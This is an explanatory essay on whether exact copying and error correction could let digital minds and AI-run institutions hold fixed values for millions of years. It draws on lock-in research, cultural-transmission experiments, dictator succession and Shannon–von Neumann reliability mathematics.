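# Exact copying and error correction of digital minds as a basis for durable values

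## The claim and the terms it uses

A digital mind is an AI system or an emulated human brain that runs as software and can be saved as a file. Several writers on the long-term future argue that such minds could hold the same values for millions of years. Human rulers die and their heirs carry on their aims only roughly, but a digital mind does not age. Anyone who has the file can make an exact copy, compare it with a copy that has spent years at work, and go back to the file if the two now want different things. Thousands of copies can also serve at once as judges, inspectors and soldiers, jobs now held by people with their own aims. If each of these steps works, the founders of an institution could fix its goals for far longer than any state in history has lasted.

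The physicist Jess Riedel gave an early version of the argument in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Holden Karnofsky defended a similar idea for societies of "digital people" in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), though he listed it among the weakest points of his broader case about AI. The fullest statement is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a wider readership in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and restated it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought.

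The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replied that immortality by itself secures neither stable values nor control of the world. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria constantly compete. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members and still change their values. Software never dies either, yet it "consistently rots". His reply bears on the whole argument, because storing a perfect copy of a mind does not by itself show that the mind will go on wanting and doing the same things.

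### Terms

Values are the goals and standards that guide what an agent does across many situations. Finnveden and colleagues include aims as varied as keeping a civilisation's decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, securing reverence for one religion, and doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

One example illustrates most of the other terms. Suppose that a country trains an AI system to interpret its constitution, and that the country's founders are content with its rulings on the day it starts work. Engineers save the system that day and never alter the file. This file is the *stored original*, a copy of a digital mind, or of a specification of its values, that is kept unchanged as the standard for later comparison. The copy that hears tax cases in the capital is a *running instance*, a copy in operation with its own inputs, memory and history.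 A second running instance, in a port court, is identical to the first in the morning but has different memories by the evening.

*Value drift* is a change in an agent's values that the earlier version would not have endorsed. The term also applies to changes across a lineage, a line of agents in which each is a copy or a product of an earlier one. For example, the port judge's values have drifted if, after thirty years of smuggling cases, the judge treats the right to a lawyer as a courtesy that the state may withdraw, and the stored original would object on hearing of this. But the judge has learned something, rather than drifted, if the judge rules differently on searches only because scanners now exist and the original would do the same once it knew about them.

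The line between the two is not always easy to draw, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that it depends on the goal. They give three grounds for suspecting drift. First, the later version's wishes may contradict a statement of the old values that is clear enough for any sensible listener to notice the conflict. Second, the earlier version, given a short but faithful summary of what the later one wants, would be confident that the later one had broken a rule meant to hold always. Third, the verdict may depend on something the judges themselves would consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

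Finnveden and colleagues define *lock-in* as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the long-term future will turn out, and after which far fewer possibilities have any real chance. Their main interest is *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. If any of twenty ideologies could prevail today, and only two could after some treaty, then the treaty locked values in, even though either of the two could still prevail. A lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for shorter spans that last millions of years and make a large difference to how good the future is.

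Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is able to do what. A mind built to dislike a certain change may be able to make that change and still never do so. They admit that their own definition has a drawback, because it counts as lock-in both a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions and the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains willing to think again. MacAskill, in Forethought's essay, adopts their definition and adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from lesser kinds of lasting influence, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear.

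A *dominant institution* has uncontested military and economic superiority. An example is a world government whose forces no remaining state or movement could resist. In Finnveden and colleagues' detailed argument, it can also produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems and tries to keep its power for as long as it can.

The older term "singleton" covers more. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses it for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to block any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. But a singleton can also form without a government, if every advanced culture comes to accept the same basic values, or if a moral code spreads whose followers favour one another, so that holdouts gain by joining. A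 hundred independent states with identical values would therefore be a singleton, even though they would contain no dominant institution. An Earth government with independent space colonies within reach would not be a singleton, however firm its hold on Earth.

A *multipolar world* has several powers, none of which can impose its will on all the others. An example would be a world with three nuclear-armed blocs, each with its own digital minds in its ministries.

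### What *AGI and Lock-in* asserts

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilisation can stabilise many of its features, in many different forms, so a great deal depends on what happens early. They contrast this view with four other pictures of the far future. In the first, humanity is almost certain to die out within a million years. In the second, intelligent life spreads through space and evolves towards maximal reproduction. In the third, moral reflection leads everyone to the same higher goal. In the fourth, the choices of intelligent beings stay unpredictable for ever. Finnveden and colleagues call only the fourth unlikely.

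They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not need superintelligence, and they do not claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives. Given AGI, they make three assertions:

1. People will be able to preserve highly nuanced specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
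2. With enough investment, people will be able to build AGI-based institutions that, with high probability, pursue such values competently and faithfully until something outside stops them or the values themselves call for a stop.
3. Such an institution could keep to its agenda for millions of years at the least, and perhaps for trillions, provided that the great majority of the world's military and economic powers joined in creating it and gave it the means to defend itself.

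The authors call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption by outsiders "solid". They are less sure that AI systems will have the intended values to begin with and then keep them. On that point, they know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could in practice eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

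The authors' confidence depends on how long the stability has to last. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because stability on that scale is compatible with complete stagnation. A civilisation that gives up economic growth and new technology meets few situations that its founders did not foresee, so its minds have little to learn and few occasions to drift. Over billions or trillions of years, a civilisation has to leave Earth, may meet aliens, and faces physical events that nobody can forecast from a few centuries of science. Aliens aside, the authors think a stable society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, though their arguments more robustly support a subjective probability of at least 20%. That figure is a judgement about whether such a society is feasible, not a forecast that anyone will build one.

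The paper separates the question of whether values could be made to last from the question of whether anyone is likely to make them last. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution whose goal they could not later change. Perhaps most people would also reach similar conclusions after long enough reflection, in which case early choices would matter less. But the paper gives some reasons to expect attempts. Past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, and a ruler could begin with a few decades of security and extend it step by step, without having to secure permanence at the outset. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's essay, arguing that events with extremely persistent effects are reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. His claim requires evidence about motives and politics that the feasibility claim does not.

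### Why durability could be good or bad

The ability to make values last would protect whatever values its holders chose. Finnveden and colleagues say that basic human rights and liberal democracy may need some of this kind of stability to survive in the long run, and they think some stability may also be necessary to prevent bad values from taking hold permanently. They are most attracted to an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few approved channels, such as voting or moral reflection. Karnofsky is warier and calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default", but he allows that locking in human rights protections could be good.

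People who make their values permanent also make their mistakes permanent. A European empire with this technology in 1700 could have made its acceptance of slavery as durable as its best laws. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views, and that a generation able to design its successors' preferences could end that process even without a dictator. Bostrom points to other correctives that a singleton would lack. When one state among many goes wrong, its rivals can overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and its citizens can learn from better-run neighbours.

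The two sides are hard to separate because the same tools serve both. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods against drift would also suppress changes that come from reflection and learning about the world, which they hope many institutions would want to keep. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid philosophical inquiry altogether, and incoherent values could then survive because nobody examined them. MacAskill describes a related difficulty as the "lock-in paradox": a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson answers that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values in this way could become the permanent ruler that MacAskill fears.

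### Five premises

For the claim to hold in the world as a whole, five things have to be true.

1. People can store values, or whole minds, and copy them without error.
2. The minds that run from the copy keep those values, or their keepers can check them and reset them.
3. Competition does not replace them with minds that hold other values.
4. Institutions run by such minds can enforce what their founders set them up to enforce.
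5. All of this holds in a world with several powers and no dominant one.

Finnveden and colleagues argue at length for exact storage, for checking and resetting, and for enforcement. They mostly assume that competition is absent, and do not argue that values could last among rival powers. In their third assertion, they assume that a large majority of the world's powers act together, and in their detailed defence of it, they assume a dominant institution.

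That assumption supports much of the rest of the paper. The authors list foreign intervention first among the reasons past regimes failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and Japan, which had almost given up guns, took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The authors answer that a unified world would have no foreigners to intervene. They grant that new technologies have often favored some values over others, but reply that this matters little once one coalition is far ahead. They expect that AI systems can be given the intended values, partly because a dominant institution could ban less trustworthy systems and so would have time for slower, more expensive methods. Their confidence about millions of years rests on a retreat into stagnation, which is safe only for an institution that can also hold back everyone else. A country that stopped its own research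 while its rivals continued would soon be unable to defend itself against them.

The authors speculate that values might stabilise by default, without a dominant institution, under four conditions: no major technologies remain to be invented, people no longer die of old age, anyone can cheaply give AI systems any goal and keep it stable, and AI systems are equally good at gaining power and resources whatever their final goals. The last condition is close to premise 3. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill briefly sketches ways several powers might each keep their values, including treaties that AI systems enforce and military technology that favours defenders. Karnofsky considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, because governments of digital people could still attack one another.

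Global value lock-in can occur without a single ruler. The definition covers "all powerful actors", so five powers with five fixed sets of values would satisfy it. But all five sets must stay fixed. If four powers preserve their founding values perfectly and the fifth is likely to adopt values from outside the surviving range, global values are not locked in.

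## How values change when organisms and cultures pass them on

Until now, people who wanted their values to outlast them have had to rely on children, pupils, books and institutions. The argument for digital minds rests on the assumption that exact copying would preserve values better than any of these. Knowing where the older methods fail helps in evaluating that assumption.

Four processes can change the values of a lineage, and monasteries that live by a written rule could undergo all of them. More careful copying would prevent only the first, *copying error*, in which a scribe leaves out the line that forbids monks to own land. In *change within a lifetime*, a monk who sincerely vowed poverty at twenty no longer believes in it at fifty, after decades of keeping the accounts. *Replacement* occurs when the old abbot dies and the monks elect a merchant's son, who reads the same rule more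 loosely. *Selection* acts across several monasteries. Those that allow landholding grow rich and found daughter houses while the strict ones die out, so the order becomes laxer even if no monk changes his mind.

### Genes

DNA is a discrete code. Each position holds one of four bases, so a copied base is either right or wrong, and slight blurring does not build up as it does in a photocopy of a photocopy. Cells also correct copying errors. The enzyme that builds a new strand adds a wrong base about once in every 100,000 and removes most of its mistakes as it goes. Other proteins then check the new strand against the old one and fix most of the remaining errors, leaving about one per billion bases, or fewer, at each cell division.

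A human sperm or egg forms after many cell divisions, and the error rate per generation is roughly 10⁻⁸ per base. A child has about six billion bases and so carries about sixty new mutations. With 25-year generations, a single line of descent would change about one base in 2,500 over a million years.

However, cells don't store an original copy of their DNA. Once both strands carry a mutation, later cells copy it as faithfully as everything else, and little except selection removes it. Selection can remove almost all changes to a protein. Histone H4, a protein around which cells wind their DNA, differs between peas and cows at only two of its 102 positions, although their last common ancestor lived more than a billion years ago. It changed so little because organisms with altered versions left fewer descendants. DNA with no function has changed beyond recognition in that time.

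There is a limit to what selection can preserve in this way, which the chemist Manfred Eigen derived in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971). Take a sequence of L bases, each with a probability u of being wrong in a new copy. The chance of a flawless copy is (1 − u)^L. Suppose that the original sequence reproduces σ times as fast as the average of its mutants. It survives in the population only if its speed makes up for its spoiled copies:

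σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or approximately L < ln(σ)/u when u is small.

If the original reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants and one base in a thousand is miscopied, the original can persist only if it is shorter than about 2,300 bases. At 1,000 bases, it makes up about 30% of the population in the long run. At 2,000 bases, its share is about 4%. Beyond the limit, its share falls to zero, even though it still reproduces ten times as fast as the mutants. (The model ignores the rare mutations that restore the original.) Longer messages therefore need more accurate copying, and a detailed specification of values would be long. Digital storage avoids the problem because redundancy can make the error rate extremely small.

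Genes influence values indirectly. A child inherits variants that affect how the brain develops, which in turn affects traits such as fearfulness, appetite and interest in other people. These traits make some values easier to acquire than others, which may be why care for one's children is found in every known society. Genes do not encode specific beliefs, such as support for trial by jury, and identical twins can vote for opposing parties even though they start with almost the same DNA. Each parent passes on a random half of their genome, so a child would differ genetically from both parents even if cells copied DNA perfectly.

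### Stories, customs and texts

People acquire a belief in trial by jury through teaching and imitation, which are much less accurate than DNA copying. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised a way to study the errors, which he described in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story or looked at a drawing and later reproduced it from memory. The next person worked from that reproduction, and so on down the chain. A Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", became shorter, lost much of its supernatural content and came to resemble an ordinary English story. In one chain of drawings, a stylised Egyptian owl turned into a cat. These errors were systematic, because people replaced unfamiliar details with what they already knew.

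In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) ran such chains with an invented language that gave random names to 27 pictures, which differed in shape, colour and movement. Each learner studied only part of the vocabulary and then named every picture, and those answers became the next learner's language. After ten learners, people made far fewer mistakes than at the start, because a simpler language had replaced the original. In one chain, a single word came to cover everything that moved horizontally.

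Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, asked people to learn how the length of one bar depended on the length of another. Each person's answers became the next person's training examples, in chains of nine people. The chains started with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random relationship. Most ended with a rising line, whatever the starting relationship.

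The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *Explaining Culture* (1996) that people seldom copy one another in any strict sense. They pick up cues from what they see and hear, and reconstruct the rest from what they already know and expect. Versions of a story or custom therefore cluster around certain forms, which he calls *attractors*. In a later essay, Sperber imagines a chain of people who each draw what the previous person drew. If the first drawing is a five-pointed star, the tenth will probably be a star too, because each person recognises a star and draws a new one without the previous drawing's wobbles. A meaningless scribble would be unrecognisable after a few steps.

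An attractor can limit how far a custom drifts. Suppose that each generation copies a custom, measured on a numerical scale, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. After 100 generations, the standard deviation of the accumulated error is 10, and it keeps growing. If each generation also moves halfway back towards an attractor before making its error, the standard deviation settles at about 1.15, even though each act of copying is as inaccurate as before.

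So a tradition can be stable without faithful copying, but it settles at the attractor, which may not be what the founders wanted. In the same calculation, if the founders begin some distance from the attractor, less than a thousandth of that distance remains after ten generations. Founders therefore need exact copies to preserve an unusual value or the fine detail of a constitution, but hardly need them if their values are close to what most people would arrive at anyway.

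Writing and printing have produced nearly exact copies of texts for centuries, but values have kept changing. Finnveden and colleagues note that the people who wrote the Bible influence today's world more than people who lived before writing. Yet nobody can now determine what they would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technologies, because they did not record enough of their views. Each generation of readers fills the gaps with its own assumptions.

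### Rulers and their successors

An institution also needs people to run it, and those people die. The economist Bryan Caplan regards this as the main weakness of totalitarian states. Finnveden and colleagues report that Caplan argued in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. As evidence, he notes in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

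Caplan thinks that a totalitarian state could last if it could produce reliable successors to its leaders. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, which restoring a ruler from a file would seem to do.

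Founders may also be more extreme than their heirs. In another post on Econlib, Caplan argues that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, so a country's prospects are bleak until the founding generation dies off. Even then, he thinks China was lucky to get a pragmatist like Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) agrees that more reform-minded leaders came to power after Stalin and Mao. But he rejects the conventional explanation and argues that Khrushchev and Deng won through prestige, manipulation and coercion. If he is right, neither man won because of his values, and a different winner might have led his country in a different direction.

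Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that ageing matters so much. In an interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes a statistical model of how age affects a leader's chance of losing power. He fitted it to databases of political leaders and used it to model a world in which authoritarian rulers do not age. Their average time in power rose by only four years, from about twelve. New dictators run a high risk of losing power, which falls as they get rid of competitors and later slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few die at home in bed, and most lose power to ambitious people around them.

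According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan puts the chance that a Stalin who didn't age would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Stalin had been dead for 65 years when they published the interview, so Caplan's figure implies a risk of losing power of about 0.3% a year. Sandberg's average rule of sixteen years implies a risk of about 6% a year, which would have given Stalin about a 2% chance of lasting those 65 years. The comparison is unfair to Caplan because Sandberg's average includes many weak rulers who fell early, whereas Stalin had already killed most of his rivals. Lasting lock-in depends less on the average dictator than on the rare one who becomes almost impossible to remove, and there have been too few of those to measure how long they would last without ageing.

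Sandberg estimates how long a ruler stays, while Caplan is concerned with what changes after the ruler has gone. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators dying in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime stayed intact through the following year in 87% of them, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the article that presents the research, they point to the resilient systems that such rulers build. This does not refute Caplan, because a count of surviving regimes misses the changes in policy and belief that he describes. Stalin and Mao, for example, both died in office during those years, and both of their parties kept power.

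Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives or better methods of holding on to power could explain the rise. He attributes the steady age of democratic leaders to regular turnover, which democratic institutions deliberately produce. Generations of voters also replace one another, and Finnveden and colleagues give this as one reason why democratic states keep changing their views.

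### How far values have moved

Hanson argues that large changes in values are normal in human history. In *On Value Drift* (2018), he compares them to a random walk with no obvious limit. He attributes most of the change to new humans, so he does not see why their new values should be less of a problem than those of new AI systems. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he gives work, family, death and international relations as examples, and says that values now change much faster than they used to. Such changes typically follow a fight between factions, and the winners then explain why everyone should be glad of the result. The approval of people today is therefore weak evidence that a change was an improvement.

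In a discussion with Hanson that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether human values have really changed that much. Hanson answered that they have, on everything from gender and religion to fashion. *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, the Foresight Institute's summary of one of his talks, presents both views. People still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, but laws and mission statements have changed a great deal. The disagreement is partly about which of these count as values. Human biology supports the needs that have barely changed. A founder who wanted to preserve a legal order or a religion would be trying to preserve the kind of values that have changed.

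The random walk is the weaker part of Hanson's case, because some of the largest changes had a direction. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy. It probably shifted values away from equality and towards accepting rank. They also note that the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Directional change is harder to prevent by correcting errors. Random errors tend to cancel out when someone compares enough copies, but a steady pressure continues to act after every correction. For example, a band of foragers with a perfect record of its egalitarian customs would still have lost its land to farmers who outnumbered it.

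### What exact copying would change

Exact copying would remove almost all copying errors. In a literate society this gain is smaller than it sounds, because printing had already removed most errors from texts before many of the changes Hanson describes.

Exact copying could also mean that a digital mind never needs a successor. If Caplan is right that succession is a major cause of ideological change, this would remove that cause. Sandberg's results suggest a limit, though, because most dictators lose power to the people around them, and a digital ruler could still face a coup. An institution might also choose to replace its digital minds with newly designed ones that work better.

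Exact copying would not prevent change within a lifetime, because AI agents can drift as they run. A drifted agent could be restored from a stored original, whereas the monastery had no way to turn a disillusioned monk of fifty back into the novice he was at twenty. But someone still has to notice the change, judge that it is drift and decide to undo it.

Selection would also remain, and exact copying could make it stronger. Part of any advantage is lost in each generation when offspring resemble their parents only loosely, but exact copies keep all of it. The Price equation describes this relationship precisely. For example, the monastic order would have become lax sooner if its rich monasteries could have copied their abbots exactly.

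## How error correction keeps stored data exact

The mathematics behind premise 1, exact storage and copying, dates from the 1940s and 1950s. It gives a very strong guarantee against small random hardware faults, but none against events that damage every copy at once. Those events limit how long a stored mind could last in practice.

### Discrete and continuous signals

Suppose a telegraph line carries either 0 volts or 1 volt, and interference shifts the voltage by a few hundredths of a volt on the way to each relay station. A station that receives 0.97 volts can send on exactly 1 volt, because the sender can only have meant 0 or 1. The next stretch of line then begins with a clean signal. If the line may carry any voltage between 0 and 1, the station cannot tell whether the sender meant 0.97 or 0.95. It can only pass on what it received, so errors accumulate from one stretch to the next.

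In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how quickly continuous signals lose accuracy. In one of his designs, the share of active wires in a bundle represents a number, so 3,000 active wires out of 10,000 stand for 0.3. Even with 20,000 wires, the number is accurate to one part in 10,000 at best, and a single operation can raise the error to about 1%. After a moderate number of operations, the results look more like random numbers than the output of a calculation. Engineers could add a device that pulls each bundle to the nearest of eleven permitted levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. That would stop the decay, but the bundle would carry discrete data and lose anything finer than a tenth.

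Finnveden and colleagues do not think this restricts digital minds much. Almost all AI systems already run on discrete numbers, and a digital machine can simulate a continuous process as precisely as its designers like. Someone who scanned a brain would have to round continuous quantities, such as the strength of each connection between neurons. That rounding would lose some detail when the scanner made the file, but copying the file would lose nothing more.

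### Majority votes and better codes

A large enough disturbance can still turn a 1 into a 0, and the relay station then sends on the wrong value as a clean signal. Protecting against this requires redundancy, and the simplest kind is to store each bit (a single 0 or 1) several times and use the majority value. If each of three copies is independently wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. An error rate of 1% falls to 0.03% with three copies and to 0.001% with five.

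Repetition is an expensive way to buy reliability. One might expect that driving the error rate towards zero would take more and more repetition, until the line carried almost no new information. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that it does not. Every noisy channel has a *capacity*, a maximum rate at which it can carry information. At any rate below the capacity, there are codes that make the chance of error as small as anyone wants. Above it, no code can do so. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity per transmitted bit is

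C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 bits per second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The line's capacity is 919 bits per second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which bits are wrong and identifying them would take 81 bits per second. A good code therefore needs only about 9% more transmission than a perfect line would, whereas sending everything three times adds 200% and still leaves some errors.

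A code has to work on long blocks of data to come close to the capacity. Shannon proved only that good codes exist. He averaged the error rate over a large collection of codes and showed that the average could be made tiny, so at least one code in the collection had to be that good. Finnveden and colleagues report that the best codes now come close to the capacity.

The theorem applies to storage if one thinks of the writer as the sender and a later reader as the receiver. The channel then gets noisier the longer the reader waits. If a bit flips with probability ε in each period, von Neumann's formula gives the probability that it is right after s periods as

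½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s.

The probability that a stored bit has flipped approaches one half over time, and at one half the capacity is zero and no code can recover anything. Someone therefore has to read the data, correct it and write it back before too many errors build up. Gács (1986) likewise notes that information stored anywhere during a computation decays unless something actively maintains it. A file meant to last a million years needs power, spare parts and regular attention throughout.

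### Computing with unreliable parts

Shannon's theorem assumes that the sender's and receiver's equipment makes no mistakes. In practice, the circuit that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann asked whether a machine could be reliable if every one of its components sometimes failed. His question applies to digital minds because they have to run as well as be stored.

Suppose that a component takes a majority vote of three inputs, each wrong with probability η, and that the component itself fails with probability ε. If all these errors are independent, its output is wrong with probability

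η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 1%, repeated votes hold the error rate at about 1.03%, no matter how many steps there are. Without the votes, it would climb towards 50%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate climbs towards 50% even with voting. In *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, Sun (2025) extends this analysis to votes among any number of inputs and finds a similar threshold.

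A result carried out of the machine on a single wire can never be more reliable than the last component that handled it. Von Neumann avoided this limit by sending every signal along a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, a further layer of components pushes the bundle back towards all active or all inactive. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear result in about 3% of operations. A bundle of 10,000 wires does so in only a few operations out of ten billion.

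He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of his time. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

These steep gains keep the cost of long computations down. The chance that one operation fails shrinks exponentially with the bundle size N, roughly as e^(−kN) for some constant k. A computation with w operations therefore fails with probability of at most about w·e^(−kN). To hold this at some small value δ, the designer needs

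N = ln(w/δ)/k.

The number of wires in each bundle grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, w, and the total work grows in proportion to w log w. In von Neumann's example, making a computation a thousand times as long adds about 3,500 wires to each bundle.

Von Neumann's argument for this logarithmic overhead was heuristic, but Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved the result rigorously, according to Pippenger's *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (1986). Some computations cannot avoid the logarithmic factor. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, by Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, identifies a flaw in an earlier proof of this and gives a valid one for deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Pippenger showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions, however large the computation. He also describes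 a scheme in which the machine alternates between computing and correcting errors, which takes about twice as long as computing alone if its components work at least 98.4% of the time.

These results guarantee that a machine carries out its program as written. If a mind's values change because it has learned something, the machine will preserve the change as faithfully as everything else.

### A petabyte for a billion years

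Finnveden and colleagues refer readers to an estimate of how much storage would keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years. Finnveden gave this worked example in reply to a question about their paper. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. A human brain has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, so a petabyte would allow one to ten bytes for each.

The example assumes that each stored bit flips with probability p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day. This rate is for computer memory, which is probably less stable than long-term storage. Once a day, the system compares all copies of each bit and sets every copy to the majority value. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

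With only one copy, there is nothing to compare it with. Each bit flips an average of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5.5 times, so its chance of never flipping is e^(−5.5), or about 0.4%. Some bits flip an even number of times and return to their original value, but by von Neumann's formula the chance that a bit is correct is still barely above one half, so the file would contain no usable information.

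With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if two flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily probability is 3p² ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years, the probability of an error is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each bit. The file has so many bits that about two million would still be wrong. Finnveden's rougher figure is a million.

With five copies, three have to flip on the same day to cause an error, and there are ten ways to choose the three, so the daily probability for each bit is 10p³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days and bits gives about 0.0001 expected errors in the file, or a 99.99% chance that every bit is right.

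| Copies of each bit | Daily chance that the vote on a bit goes wrong | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no vote | 4 × 10¹⁵ (half the file) |
| 3 | 6.8 × 10⁻²² | 2,000,000 |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.000000000000005 |

Daily correction matters because it gives errors less time to coincide. If the system corrected five copies only once a year, about 13 bits would be wrong after a billion years. Once three of the five copies agree on the wrong value for a bit, the next correction changes the other two to match, and later corrections preserve the error.

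Fires, earthquakes and careless deletions can destroy all the copies at one site. The example therefore puts a complete five-copy archive at each of five sites. It assumes each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its archive on any given day, or about one loss every three years, and that staff replace a lost archive within a day. The chance of all five sites losing their archives on the same day is (0.001)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵. Over 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, this adds up to about 0.04%, which leaves a 99.96% chance that there is always at least one intact archive. The 25 copies take up 25 petabytes.

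The arithmetic is therefore correct, but it assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. It would not apply to a hard disk left in a cave, which would eventually lose its magnetism.

### When copies fail together

Every step in the example multiplies probabilities together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that some event destroys every copy at every site, and that such an event happens on average once in a million years. The chance of getting through a billion years without one is

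e^(−1,000,000,000 / 1,000,000) = e^(−1000) ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁴.

The number of copies does not appear in this formula, so a thousand sites would be no safer than five. For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, such an event would have to be rarer than once in 100 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe. Over shorter periods, the event could be more frequent. If it happens once in a million years on average, the chance of surviving the first million is 37%.

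Even slight dependence between the five sites makes losing all of them at once far more likely. Suppose that one in every million losses at a site comes from a cause that hits all five, and the rest are purely local. Shared losses then have a probability of 10⁻⁹ per day, a million times that of five independent losses, and about 365 would be expected in a billion years.

A faulty update to the program that makes the daily corrections could also overwrite every copy within a day, since that program presumably runs at every site. Founders could lower this risk by having separate teams write different programs for different sites and by never updating all the programs at once, though the teams might still make the same mistake.

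Von Neumann called his assumption about failures unrealistic, since real components fail at different rates, and those rates change with each component's inputs, history and surroundings. Pippenger's analysis requires only that each component works with at least some fixed probability, whatever has happened to the others, so failures need not be fully independent. A power surge that ruins a whole room of machines violates even this weaker condition.

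Finnveden and colleagues accept that only small hardware errors are independent, since a meteor that hits a computer would affect all its bits at once. They answer that large events are rare and usually easy to notice, so people can replace the damaged copy with one from another site. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then destroy every copy. They expect a well-prepared AI civilisation to survive natural catastrophes by using energy sources that do not depend on sunlight. Intelligent action is harder to rule out, because someone who alters data deliberately can look for a change that gets past every safeguard. The probabilities for random noise do not apply to such changes.

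Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent lock-in, draws a stronger conclusion from the paper, that a digital entity could preserve its control over some domain "without error in perpetuity". The calculations do not support this, because they concern only files, and control also depends on what rivals do. Even for files, any cause of error that the copies share will eventually occur if its rate stays constant, however low. Independent errors also accumulate, and the five-copy file has an even chance of containing an error after about seven trillion years unless someone adds more copies.

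The group also suggests breaking a harmful lock-in by adding random noise to the AI system that maintains it. This could work on an unprotected system, though the group admits the noise would probably make the system less capable. But a system that regularly compared its copies would remove the noise, unless the noise reached most of the copies before the next comparison.

### Faults in real data centres

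Crashes do little harm to stored data, because operators notice them and go back to the last saved version. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *Silent data corruption* is more dangerous, because the program finishes normally and gives no warning that its output is wrong, so the error can enter the saved version too.

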